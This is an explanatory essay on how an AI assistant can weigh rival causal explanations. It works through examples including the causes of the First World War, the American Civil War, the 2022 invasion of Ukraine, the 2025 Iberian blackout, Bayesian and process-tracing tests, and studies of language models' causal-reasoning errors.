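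Christopher Clark challenged that agreement in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012). He drew on sources in many languages and examined Serbia, Russia and France much more closely than most earlier historians had. He concluded that leaders in every capital had been willing to risk war. The Irish Times' *The war to end all war* (2014) quotes him as writing that there is no smoking gun, "or rather there is one in the hands of every major character".

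Clark's critics object mainly to what he left out. Mombauer notes that the book omits much of the evidence of German scheming before the war. The German historian Gerd Krumeich still holds Germany most responsible, because its leaders used the crisis to test whether Russia was ready to fight. Others dislike the title, *The Sleepwalkers*, because they think the statesmen of 1914 knew the risks.

Claims about what most historians think also go out of date. In History Today's *‘Disputing Disaster’ by Perry Anderson review*, the historian Hew Strachan writes that scholars now lean towards shared responsibility, as they did in the early 1930s. *Prudence vs Recklessness* (Schroeder, 2025) describes the view centred on Germany as the majority one, but Schroeder died in 2020, so his description is older than its publication date suggests.

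### Why historians reach different answers

New documents have changed opinion more than once, but they rarely settle what someone intended. In *An Identity of Opinion* (2007), May and Williamson thought historians were still far from clear about what the men in power believed was happening. Sean McMeekin and Krumeich, for example, agree on most of the facts about Russia's first military steps but disagree about the motive. On 24 and 25 July, Russia's ministers decided to prepare a partial mobilisation. McMeekin regards this as a smokescreen, because Russia had no workable plan for mobilising only part of its army. Krumeich sees it as a form of armed diplomacy that left room for talks.

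Historians also compare the outbreak of war with different alternatives. McMeekin rejects conscription and the arms race as sufficient explanations because both were just as advanced during the Balkan crises of 1908–09 and 1912–13, which did not lead to a general war. That argument works if the question is why a general war began in 1914 rather than 1912, but not why it spread as far as it did. Mombauer reports that historians no longer see the alliance system as a cause of the war. That view goes too far if the question is why a Balkan conflict reached France.

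Jahn (2014), in *Nobody Slid into It*, treats the First World War as several wars between pairs of states, each started deliberately by politicians. The question of why the war began then becomes several questions, and an explanation of Austria-Hungary's attack on Serbia need not also explain Germany's attack on Belgium.

Some disagreements arise because historians study the war's causes at different levels. Fischer concentrated on politics inside Germany, while Clark and many recent historians follow the decisions of individual ministers and diplomats. Schroeder looks at the international system. He compares Germany and Austria-Hungary to poker players who are losing, believe the game is rigged, and kick over the table, but he adds that the other powers had been breaking the rules for 25 years. For 25 days after the assassination, no government tried to organise joint mediation by the great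 powers, once a normal way to handle a crisis.

Schroeder's dispute with the majority he describes is about a counterfactual. He thinks Germany and Austria-Hungary had no realistic peaceful way to deal with the threats they faced. His opponents think they had one, and that Europe would have stayed at peace if they had taken it.

People also mix up cause and blame. Fay believed that the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, could probably have prevented the war by telling Germany early that Britain would fight, or by telling France and Russia that it would not. If so, Grey's silence was one of the causes. That doesn't mean he was to blame, since his cabinet was divided and he could not honestly promise to fight.

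People can also mistake an argument about blame for an argument about causes. German leaders wanted to fight before Russia became too strong. According to H-Diplo/ISSF's summary, Marc Trachtenberg argues that this would not make Germany primarily responsible if Russian and French leaders were thinking the same way. Even if he is right about responsibility, Germany's fear of Russia could still have been a cause of the war.

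Nearly all historians nevertheless accept that Austria-Hungary and Germany began the July Crisis, and that leaders in Vienna wanted a war against Serbia. They also agree that no country was solely responsible and that nobody in power wanted a world war lasting years. Most think the war was avoidable even after the assassination, although Schroeder believed that a general war was likely sooner or later.

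### When specialists largely agree

Historians have no comparable dispute about the central cause of the American Civil War of 1861–65, which was slavery. But in a 2011 Pew Research Center survey, 48% of Americans said the war was mainly about states' rights, and 38% said mainly about slavery. Language models learn from the writing of both historians and the public, so an assistant could easily mistake a popular dispute for a scholarly one.

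Some of the best evidence comes from four of the states that left the Union. South Carolina, Mississippi, Georgia and Texas published declarations of their reasons. Mississippi's delegates wrote that their position was "thoroughly identified with the institution of slavery". South Carolina's delegates complained that northern states would not return people who had escaped slavery, and that those states had elected a president, Abraham Lincoln, who was hostile to slavery.

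The delegates had no reason to invent a concern for slavery or to hide one, since they were writing partly for other slaveholding states that they hoped would join them. Their statements therefore deserve less suspicion than the flattering reasons governments often give for what they do. In March 1861, the Confederate vice-president, Alexander Stephens, also called slavery the immediate cause of the break. He and other Confederate leaders emphasized states' rights much more after they had lost the war, when slavery had become harder to defend.

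The main rival explanations, states' rights and tariffs, fit this evidence badly. In the declarations, southern delegates condemned northern states for using their own powers to obstruct a federal law on escaped slaves, which they would be unlikely to do if states' rights were their main concern. Georgia's delegates mentioned import tariffs in their declaration, but described that dispute as settled in the South's favour in 1846.

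Suppose an assistant lists slavery, states' rights, tariffs and cultural differences as four theories of the war. Each has had defenders, so every sentence in the answer could be true. But the answer would create false balance, because many readers would conclude that historians take all four about equally seriously. The list would also present slavery and states' rights as alternatives, although the right the seceding states most wanted to protect was the right to own slaves.

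Agreement about the central cause does not answer every question about the war. Slavery explains why the southern states seceded, but Lincoln's government first fought to preserve the Union, not to free the slaves. Historians still argue about why politicians failed to compromise in 1861 when they had done so in 1850. An assistant can give a single account of secession and competing hypotheses about the failed compromise.

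### A war whose archives are closed

On 24 February 2022, Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, eight years after it seized Crimea and fighting began in the east of the country. Russia's records of that decision are closed, and both governments promote their own accounts of the war.

In 1914, foreign ministries rushed out collections of documents to justify themselves. The French collection made it look as if Russia had ordered general mobilisation in response to Austria-Hungary's. In fact Russia's order came first, but historians could show this only after other records became available.

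Scholars have offered several explanations for the invasion of 2022.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The expansion of NATO, the Western military alliance, threatened Russia (the political scientist John Mearsheimer) | NATO declared in 2008 that Ukraine would become a member, and in December 2021 Russia demanded an end to the alliance's expansion | Ukraine was not close to joining in 2022, and Russia did not attack Finland when it joined in 2023 |
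| President Vladimir Putin wanted to bring Ukraine back under Russian control | Putin wrote in July 2021 that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and in 2022 Russia claimed to annex four more Ukrainian regions | Putin had expressed similar views for years, so they do not explain the timing |
| A democratic Ukraine threatened Putin's rule at home (the political scientists Robert Person and Michael McFaul) | Russia seized Crimea in 2014, just after mass protests had driven out Ukraine's pro-Russian president | The protests also moved Ukraine closer to the West, so the same evidence fits the other two explanations |
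| Russian leaders expected a quick victory | Russian troops drove straight for Kyiv, apparently expecting the government to collapse | This explains why they thought they could win, but not why they wanted to invade |

These explanations are partly compatible. Putin could have feared NATO, wanted control of Ukraine and underestimated Ukrainian resistance all at once. The disagreement is about whether Russia would still have invaded if NATO had ruled out Ukrainian membership, and no public document settles that.

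An assistant should therefore be much more confident about who invaded than about why. It should state plainly that Russia invaded Ukraine, and attribute each government's reasons to that government. It should also say when there is evidence against a stated reason. For example, Putin claimed to be stopping a genocide in eastern Ukraine, but in March 2022 the International Court of Justice said it had seen no evidence for this.

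Surveys of specialists can help if the assistant checks who took part. History Today points out that theorists of international relations still rely on Fischer's account of why war began in 1914, long after historians moved the debate on. If both groups were surveyed about the war in Ukraine, their answers might differ just as much.

Searching the news does not remove the problem. Makhortykh and colleagues (2024) tested how the chatbots Perplexity, Google Bard and Bing Chat handled Russian disinformation about the war. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) says this work suggests that models may pick up a false claim from a reputable article and miss that the article debunks it.

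### How models handle contested history

Ortu and colleagues ran a much broader test with a dataset called HistoricalMisinfo, which covers 500 contested events in 45 countries and regions, mostly from the twentieth and twenty-first centuries. For each event, they wrote a factual account based on mainstream scholarship and a "revisionist" one, meaning a distortion that a government or political movement has promoted. Historians also use the word for colleagues like Fay, who revise an accepted view in light of new evidence, which is a normal part of their work.

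The researchers turned each event into 11 kinds of request, including a plain question, a textbook chapter, a museum label, a social media post and a debate. They put these requests to five small or medium-sized models, all much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Three other models then judged, by majority vote, whether each response was closer to the factual account or the revisionist one. In a second round, the researchers explicitly pushed for the revisionist version, for example by asking for a post defending a country against "false accusations".

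| Model | Non-factual responses to neutral requests | Non-factual responses to requests for the revisionist version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

When the models failed on neutral requests, they endorsed the revisionist account outright only 0.8% to 4.2% of the time. More often, they left out or softened the worst facts, or treated the two accounts as equally valid. Social media posts, museum labels, speeches and debates produced the most failures, while fact checks and textbook chapters produced few. An assistant should be especially careful when someone wants a short answer, because the facts it drops may be the most important.

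The second column of figures is harder to interpret. A model can write a one-sided speech on request without being wrong about the facts, and the person asking may know it is one-sided. But someone who believes the revisionist account might word the request the same way and take the speech as confirmation.

The dataset also has limits that matter for causal questions. No professional historians helped build it, and seven countries account for 84% of the events. The rate for Iran, the highest of any country, comes from a single event. To check the judging models, five graduate students rated 30 responses, and the models' majority verdict matched the students' in 86% of cases.

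A more basic problem is that each event has only two reference accounts. This works reasonably well for Holocaust denial, where one account is true and the other false, but it would work badly for 1914. If the factual account followed Fischer, the judges might count an answer based on Clark as revisionist, and might mark an answer down for false balance if it gave both views. Their instructions tell them to accept any plausible scholarly explanation when the exact mechanism is disputed, but they still have only two accounts to compare with the answer. A better test of causal questions would include several defensible accounts, with notes from historians on how much support each has.

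### An answer about 1914

If someone asks why the First World War began and gives no other context, they are probably comparing the war with continued peace in the summer of 1914, so the answer should concentrate on the July Crisis. The assistant can state undisputed events without hedging, but should be cautious about how much each decision mattered. It should also separate blame from causation, because a reader may otherwise take "Austria-Hungary attacked first" as a complete moral verdict.

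> The war began because Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia, with German support, and the other great powers joined in. On 28 June 1914, a Bosnian Serb nationalist killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary's leaders decided to use the murder to crush Serbia, and Germany backed them despite the risk of war with Russia. Russia mobilised in support of Serbia. Germany then declared war on Russia and its ally France, and Britain entered the war when Germany invaded Belgium. Historians agree on these events but not on how much each decision mattered. Some put most weight on Germany and Austria-Hungary's decisions to risk a European war. Others, such as Christopher Clark, think that Russia, France and Serbia also did a lot to cause it. A smaller group argues that the great powers had stopped following the rules that once kept the peace, so a major war was likely sooner or later.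 Most historians think that the war could have been avoided. On the separate question of blame, hardly any historian now blames one country alone, but many still think that Germany and Austria-Hungary deserve the largest share. Your own answer will depend partly on whether you think that fear of a stronger Russia excuses starting a war.

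## Testing rival explanations against the evidence

An assistant can't tell whether an event needs one explanation or several until it has compared the possible explanations. It lists them, works out what each one predicts, and looks for evidence that fits some predictions but not others. The procedure is much the same for a war, a market crash or a power cut.

### Listing explanations and what they predict

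Suppose a small airline cancels 50 of its 100 flights one Friday, and a stranded passenger asks an AI assistant why. The obvious explanations are a crew shortage, a software failure and bad weather. The assistant should also consider chance and combinations of causes, which people tend to forget because they make poor stories.

If the airline normally cancels 2% of its flights, and each cancellation is independent of the others, it will cancel four or more out of 100 on about one day in seven. Four cancellations therefore need no special explanation, but 50 do. Joint causes are more plausible here; for example, the software may have failed on a day when the airline had too few spare crew to recover.

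*Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that includes chance as an explicit option. The system matches news to daily price changes on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. It chooses among the day's news stories and a "null event", which means that none of the stories explains the change. It handles joint causes less well because it assumes that a single event causes each change. Yu and colleagues defend this as a simplification that suits prediction markets, but it would not suit most wars or power cuts.

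The assistant then works out what each explanation predicts. Bad weather should have grounded other airlines at the same airports. A software failure should have stopped flights everywhere at once, including at airports with plenty of crew. A crew shortage would probably have built up over the morning. Crowded terminals fit all three explanations, so evidence of crowds can't help the assistant choose between them. The assistant should also put equal effort into searching for evidence of each explanation, since a search for "airline software failure" will mostly find pages about software failures.

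Four checks eliminate many candidates quickly.

| Check | Question | How an explanation could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Did the proposed cause come first? | The software crashed at 9:00, but the cancellations began at 6:00 |
| Direction | Could the outcome have produced the supposed cause? | Cancelled flights left crews in the wrong cities, so the shortage came afterwards |
| Mechanism | Did the steps in between happen? | The software that crashed only handled loyalty points |
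| Counterfactual | Would the outcome have happened anyway? | A storm had already closed the airline's main airport for the day |

The counterfactual check is hardest because nobody can observe the same Friday without the software failure. The best substitute is a comparison with a similar case, such as another airline that uses different software at the same airports.

### Process tracing

Political scientists use a more formal version of these checks called process tracing. A researcher studies one case in detail and, for each explanation, looks for evidence that should exist if it is true, such as orders, memos or timestamps. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera classified the tests by how much they can prove.

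A hoop test is one that an explanation must pass to remain in contention. If bad weather grounded the flights, there must have been bad weather somewhere on the network. Clear skies everywhere would rule out that explanation, but a storm would do little to confirm it, because storms often pass without grounding half an airline's flights. The French account of 1914, in which Russia mobilised in response to Austria-Hungary, failed a hoop test when historians established that Russia's order came first.

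A smoking-gun test is one that only one explanation is likely to pass. A 5:52 a.m. message telling staff to cancel flights because the scheduling system had crashed would come close to proving a software failure. If no such message turns up, a software failure is still possible, because managers may have given the order by phone.

The tests differ in how likely the evidence is if the explanation is true and how likely it is if the explanation is false. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds on an explanation by this ratio gives the new odds. The table uses illustrative numbers and includes Van Evera's other two tests, the straw in the wind and the doubly decisive test. Whether an explanation passes or fails, the result is weak evidence in the first and strong evidence in the second.

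| Test | Chance of the evidence if true | Chance if false | Finding it multiplies the odds by | Not finding it multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.10 |
| Smoking gun | 0.30 | 0.01 | 30 | 0.71 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 | 0.05 |

The last column applies only if somebody has searched properly for the evidence. Russia's records of its decision to invade Ukraine in 2022 are closed, so the lack of a public memo about NATO is almost no evidence about how much NATO mattered.

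### Weighing several explanations at once

Bayes' theorem extends this to a list of explanations. The assistant starts with a prior, the probability of each explanation before the new evidence. It multiplies each prior by the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if that explanation is true. It then divides each product by the sum of the products, so that the results, called posteriors, add up to 1.

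For the airline, the evidence is that all 50 cancellations appeared within ten minutes, at every airport. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew shortage | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Software failure | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Bad weather | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Crew shortage was the most likely explanation at first because it is the most common cause of mass cancellations in this example. Software failure then became more likely because the evidence was three times as likely under a software failure as under a crew shortage.

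The 0.60 looks more precise than it is. The priors could come from records of past cancellations, but the likelihoods are guesses. If the likelihood for a crew shortage were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the posteriors would be 0.50 for the crew shortage, 0.45 for the software and 0.05 for the weather, making the crew shortage the most likely explanation. The assistant should try other reasonable numbers before it writes an answer. Here it could tell the passenger that a software failure is the most likely explanation but that a crew shortage remains plausible, and it should leave out the 60% figure.

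The calculation also assumes that the true explanation is on the list. Suppose the assistant assigns a prior of 0.10 to an explanation it hasn't thought of, scales the other priors down to match, and gives the evidence a likelihood of 0.3 under this unknown explanation. The posterior probability is then 0.54 for software failure and 0.10 for the unknown explanation.

Evidence also loses value when it isn't independent. If two witnesses' independent accounts each triple the odds of a software failure, together they multiply the odds by nine, but two newspaper articles copied from the same press release would only triple them, because the second article adds no new information.

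When causes can act together, the assistant also has to give their combination its own row. The first table treats a crew shortage and a software failure as mutually exclusive, so any support for one counts against the other, even if both could have contributed.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew shortage only | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| Software failure only | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
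| Both | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Bad weather | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The chance that the software contributed is now about 0.7, up from 0.4. The evidence for the software barely lowered the chance that a crew shortage contributed, which is still about 0.6. The two figures add up to more than 1 because both causes could have contributed. Neither figure measures how much a cause contributed, so a 70% chance that the software played a part does not mean that it caused 70% of the cancellations.

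### A method from intelligence agencies

Intelligence analysts face the same problem when they have to explain a troop movement or an explosion from incomplete reports. Many learn the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. The analyst draws a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis. Evidence that fits every hypothesis doesn't help the analyst choose between them. The analyst then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it. The method is meant to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and trust evidence for what one already believes.

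*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports an experiment in which fifty intelligence analysts were randomly assigned to use the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) or not. Those who used ACH were less likely to take account of base rates, meaning how common each possibility was to begin with. Dhami and colleagues point out that American and British government handbooks recommend ACH although researchers have seldom tested it.

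An earlier paper on the same experiment, *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), found that analysts trained in ACH gave less consistent and slightly less accurate probabilities than untrained analysts did. Adjusting the probabilities so that they added up correctly, and averaging the judgements of several analysts, helped much more. In a separate experiment, reported in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) gave 227 participants evidence from sources of varying reliability, which is closer to real intelligence work. ACH again brought no advantage. Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence.

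One reason is that ACH does not include priors. Suppose crew shortages cause nine in ten mass cancellations and software failures cause the rest, with the same likelihoods as before. Bayes' theorem gives the crew shortage a posterior probability of 0.75. An analyst who counts only the evidence against each hypothesis would choose the software failure, because the simultaneous cancellations fit a crew shortage badly.

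Listing hypotheses may still be useful despite these results. Participants in Mandel's and Karvetski's studies received the hypotheses, so the studies could not test whether ACH helps people think of an explanation they would otherwise have missed. All the participants were also human, so the results may not apply to an AI assistant. An assistant can sensibly keep the table, which makes useless evidence easy to spot, and replace the counting rule with priors and likelihoods.

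### Calculating a probability for a heatwave

For some events, scientists can calculate the probabilities that an assistant would otherwise have to guess. After a heatwave, climate researchers estimate the chance of one at least that severe in today's climate (p1) and in a climate without human-caused warming (p0). They get these figures from long weather records and from many runs of climate models, with and without human emissions. The attributable fraction is:

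attributable fraction = 1 − p0/p1

Suppose such a heatwave now has a 1 in 10 chance of happening each year but would have had a 1 in 100 chance without the warming. The fraction is 1 − (1/100)/(1/10), or 0.9. A century of today's climate would have about ten of these heatwaves instead of one, so nine of the ten are extra. If warming never prevents such a heatwave, there is about a 90% chance that any particular one would not have happened without the warming.

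That makes warming close to a necessary cause, but it is far from sufficient, because even today nine years in ten pass without such a heatwave. That week's weather pattern still matters. Warming may have added only a degree or two to a week that would have been hot anyway, and it did not supply 90% of the heat.

Two studies of the 2010 Russian heatwave appeared to contradict each other. Dole and colleagues (2011) concluded that the heatwave was mainly natural, while Rahmstorf and Coumou (2011) estimated an 80% chance that Moscow's record July temperature would not have occurred without climate warming. Otto and colleagues (2012) showed that the two conclusions were compatible, because the first study examined the heatwave's size and the second examined its probability.

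The number also depends on uncertain estimates. If p0 could be anywhere from 1 in 200 to 1 in 50, the fraction in the example ranges from 0.95 to 0.8, and the assistant should give that range. A claim about the First World War such as "Germany was 70% of the cause" lacks even this basis, because nobody can run the summer of 1914 a thousand times without the German promise of support and count how often war breaks out.

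### The Iberian blackout, from first guesses to final report

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Officials published their findings in stages over the next eleven months, so the best answer to "What caused the blackout?" changed several times.

Explanations for the blackout appeared within hours. News agencies reported that the Portuguese grid operator, REN, had blamed a rare "induced atmospheric vibration". According to AFP's *Spain grid operator rules out cyberattack for blackout* (2025), REN denied issuing the statement. Live Science's *What is 'induced atmospheric vibration' and did it really cause power outages* quotes REN as saying on the afternoon of the blackout that there had been a large voltage fluctuation in the Spanish grid. This was much closer to the eventual findings, but it did not explain why the voltage had fluctuated.

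The Spanish prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, said the government was not ruling out any hypothesis. On Tuesday, Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, reported that nobody had broken into its control systems. One of its officials thought the first plants to drop out could well have been solar. Some newspapers blamed green energy. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2025) notes that the *Daily Telegraph* ran the headline "Net-zero blamed for blackout chaos" above an article that called the cause unclear.

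The Spanish environment minister, Sara Aagesen, replied that the grid had worked perfectly before with a similar mix of energy sources. This is a good argument against solar power as the whole explanation of why the grid failed on that day rather than another. It does not stop solar power from being a background condition. A good answer on 29 April would have been:

> Nobody knows yet why about 15 gigawatts of generation, 60% of what Spain was using, disappeared from the grid within five seconds. The Spanish operator has found no sign of an intrusion into its control systems. Solar plants may have been among the first to disconnect, but that wouldn't show that solar power caused the blackout. The story about an "atmospheric vibration" has no known source.

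Many commentators suspected a lack of inertia. The heavy turbines in thermal power stations resist changes in the grid's frequency, which should stay at 50 cycles per second, and solar panels have no turbines. If this explanation were right, the frequency should have become abnormal before the generators disconnected. On 9 May, ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published a timeline that showed the opposite order. From 12:32:57, about 2.2 gigawatts of generation in southern Spain disconnected over 20 seconds, which made the frequency fall and the voltage rise. The abnormal frequency was therefore probably an effect of the disconnections rather than their cause.

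On 17 June, the Government of Spain (2025) presented its own report, which found no evidence of a cyberattack and traced the collapse to excessive voltage. The report gave three reasons for the excessive voltage: the grid had too little capacity to control voltage, operators' measures against earlier power oscillations raised it, and some plants disconnected when they apparently shouldn't have. Aagesen warned that some of the data were contradictory or incomplete.

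Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025), published the next day, agreed about the voltage but blamed the power plants, saying they had not absorbed reactive power as the rules required. Reactive power flows back and forth in an alternating-current system without doing useful work, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. The government was more critical of Red Eléctrica, noting that one of the ten thermal plants scheduled to control the voltage had withdrawn the evening before the blackout and that the operator had not replaced it for the middle of the day.

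Since Red Eléctrica had an obvious interest in where the blame fell, an assistant should have trusted it more on points that the government confirmed than on those it disputed. A good answer on 18 June would have been:

> The voltage on the Spanish grid rose too high, so power plants disconnected to protect themselves, which pushed the voltage up further until the system collapsed. The government and the grid operator agree on this but disagree about why the voltage got out of control. The operator says that power plants broke the rules, while the government says that the operator may also have scheduled too few plants to control it. A European inquiry is still under way.

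ENTSO-E's *28 April blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025) announced the factual report of the inquiry into the blackout on 3 October. The report described the sequence of events in detail but left the root causes for later. After its release, an assistant could have been more confident about what happened, but still had no grounds for settling the dispute over why.

The final report came out on 20 March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists the 49 members of the panel behind it, whose two leaders came from grid operators in Austria and Hungary that the blackout had not affected. They concluded that many factors had interacted. The briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), shows how:

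- Operators followed an agreed procedure to damp the oscillations. It worked, but it left some lines carrying less power, which raises the voltage.
- Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, against 420 in Portugal. That left little room between the permitted maximum and the level at which generators disconnect.
- Conventional plants did not control the voltage effectively. Some diverged from the rules, but the rules also set no requirement for how plants should respond to rapid changes.
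- Many renewable plants ran in a mode that did not respond to the voltage at all.
- Operators had to switch on by hand the devices that lower the voltage. At 12:32, only about 58% of that capacity was connected, and there was no time to add the rest.

When the voltage rose quickly, generators disconnected and stopped absorbing reactive power, so it rose further. A good answer now is:

> The blackout had several causes. The Spanish grid was poorly equipped to hold its voltage down because of how operators, conventional plants and renewable plants worked and the rules they followed. Measures to calm earlier oscillations had also raised the voltage. When it began to climb quickly, generators disconnected one after another, and each loss pushed it higher.

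If the person asks specifically about renewables, the assistant should avoid both popular answers, that they caused the blackout and that they hardly mattered. Science Feedback's *What caused Iberia’s blackout?* (2025), a fact-check updated after each official report, rightly says that there is no reason to single them out. But its claim that they played "at most, a very minor part" goes further than the panel did. ENTSO-E's briefing lists the fixed mode of the renewable plants among the key factors and does not rank those factors.

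The panel said its report did not assign liability, which is still in dispute. Euronews' *Repsol sues Spanish power firms for €120m over 2025 blackout* (2026) reported in November that the oil company had sued Red Eléctrica and three electricity distributors. On 3 December, El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported that the Spanish regulator was preparing its first penalties over the blackout. A fine would show that a company broke a rule, but not that compliance would have prevented the blackout. Inquiries that end as clearly as ENTSO-E's are also useful for grading assistants' earlier answers.

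### Where language models go wrong

Language models have made some of the same mistakes as the early commentators. In *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 short stories, each built around a known chain of causes. Some stories told the events in order and others told them backwards. In one backwards story, a charity fundraiser was possible because of a wine tasting, which someone had organised because of an art exhibition. GPT-4o did well when the events were in order and much worse when they were backwards, because it tended to treat the event mentioned first as the cause. News reports usually begin with the outcome, so an assistant that reads them this way could easily reverse cause and effect.

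The models also relied on general knowledge about what usually causes what. In one story, a stressful job led to a lack of sleep, which unexpectedly made a woman happier. A model could misjudge whether the job had led to her happiness by relying on how stressful jobs usually affect people instead of on the story. An assistant makes the same mistake if it attributes any fall in share prices to higher interest rates.

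Asking the model to reason step by step did not help much. Asking it to draw the whole causal graph first, and then answer from the graph, largely avoided both errors. But the benefit disappeared when Yamin and colleagues gave the model the original story along with its graph. This suggests that an assistant should extract a timeline and a set of causal links from its sources, and then check its draft against those links instead of rereading the most vivid article.

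All three models are now old, but newer studies have found related weaknesses. *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts* (Anuyah, Shajee-Mohan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open-source models on finding causes and effects in texts. The best model at detecting causal links, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, scored just under 50%. Models did best when a single sentence stated the link outright, and much worse when the link was implicit, ran across several sentences or was one of several in the text. The September survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes current models as strong on short yes-or-no questions but limited when an event has several causes of different strengths.

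*From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence. It reports tests of 12 open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers asked each model whether one thing directly causes another, in subjects such as medicine and river ecology, and how confident it was in its answer. For example, exposure to a virus leads to a positive test only through infection, so the correct answer is that exposure does not directly cause the positive test. The researchers then compared the models' answers with published causal graphs.

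| True relation between A and B | How often models wrongly said that A directly causes B | Share of those errors with stated confidence of 80% or more |
|---|---|---|
| A causes B only through something else | 40.0% | 80.8% |
| B directly causes A | 36.0% | 84.6% |
| Neither of these | 28.2% | 78.4% |

Reversing a cause and its effect makes an assistant's explanation wrong. Leaving out a step between them is often less serious, because an indirect cause is still a cause. But the omission matters when the missing step is the important one. For example, someone who hears that oscillations caused the Iberian blackout will not learn that the measures taken against the oscillations raised the voltage.

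Stated confidence did not help find the errors. For the larger models, a correct answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one only about 45% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Kumar and colleagues got better results by putting each question to the same model in five different ways and measuring how often the answers matched. By this measure, correct answers scored higher than wrong ones 77% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant across the six graphs, so the method is promising but not yet established.

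The study also used only one reference graph per subject, and experts might reasonably have drawn some of the links differently. Its questions were about general relations between variables, not the causes of one event, and the models had no documents to consult. The error rates don't carry over to the best models of December 2026, which are much stronger than any of the 12 tested.

*Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference* (2026) also found that models consistently overestimate causal links. Models that reason at length did best, but scores fell when the evaluation took uncertainty into account. An assistant can guard against seeing too many causes by including "no causal link" among the possible answers for every pair of events, and by asking itself the same question in several ways before answering.

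## What readers do with confident and hedged explanations

An assistant can test its explanation carefully and still leave the reader with a false belief. Someone who asks why Spain lost power in April 2025, for example, may take a tentative answer for a firm one, or reject a correct answer because it sounded unsure. Researchers have studied these reactions for decades, but their studies don't all measure the same thing.

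| Outcome | What a researcher would want to know about that reader |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Does the explanation feel complete? |
| Trust | Does the reader think the assistant is a reliable source? |
| Reliance | Does the reader repeat or act on the answer without checking it? |
| Accuracy | Does the reader end up believing something true? |
| Understanding | Could the reader use the explanation to judge whether another country's grid is at risk? |

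Changing the answer can improve one of these and make another worse. Longer answers, for example, make readers more confident but no better at spotting mistakes.

### What makes an explanation satisfying

People find an outcome easier to explain once they know it happened. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave participants a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. Participants who weren't told the outcome put the chance of a British victory at about one in three, while those told that the British had won put it at well over half. Groups told that the Gurkhas had won, or that the war had ended in stalemate, also rated the outcome they had heard as more likely.

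This is hindsight bias. The outcome Fischhoff's participants had heard also affected which facts in the account they thought mattered. Something similar may happen to people who read about 1914. Because they know that a general war followed, the alliances look decisive and the earlier crises that ended peacefully are easy to forget. Fischhoff and Paul Slovic found in 1977 that the bias shrank when people had to explain how a different result could have happened. An assistant can do some of this for the reader by mentioning a point at which events might have gone another way.

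People also tend to prefer explanations with few causes. Tania Lombrozo showed this in 2007 by asking participants to diagnose sick aliens with two symptoms. One disease could have caused both symptoms, or two diseases could have caused one each. Most people chose the single disease, and many still chose it when they were given figures that made the two diseases more likely.

This preference has limits. In a 2017 study by Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues, people rating answers to everyday why questions preferred those that described more causal mechanisms. The two results may be compatible, because two unrelated diseases look like a coincidence, whereas the steps in a good story lead to one another. But each added step could be wrong. A story with five steps, each 90% likely to be right given the steps before it, has only a 59% chance of being right as a whole. A reader may still find it more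 convincing than a story with two steps.

Explanations that come to mind easily are attractive too. White, Penner-Wilger and Broad (2015), in *Historical Cognition*, asked Canadian undergraduates to explain the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 and the attacks of 11 September 2001. The students then rated how satisfying they found several explanations from conventional history and from conspiracy theories. They preferred the historical explanations overall, but less strongly for 11 September. Students who found it easy to produce their own explanation were more satisfied with the historical accounts of Pearl Harbor, but for 11 September they were more satisfied with the conspiracy theories.

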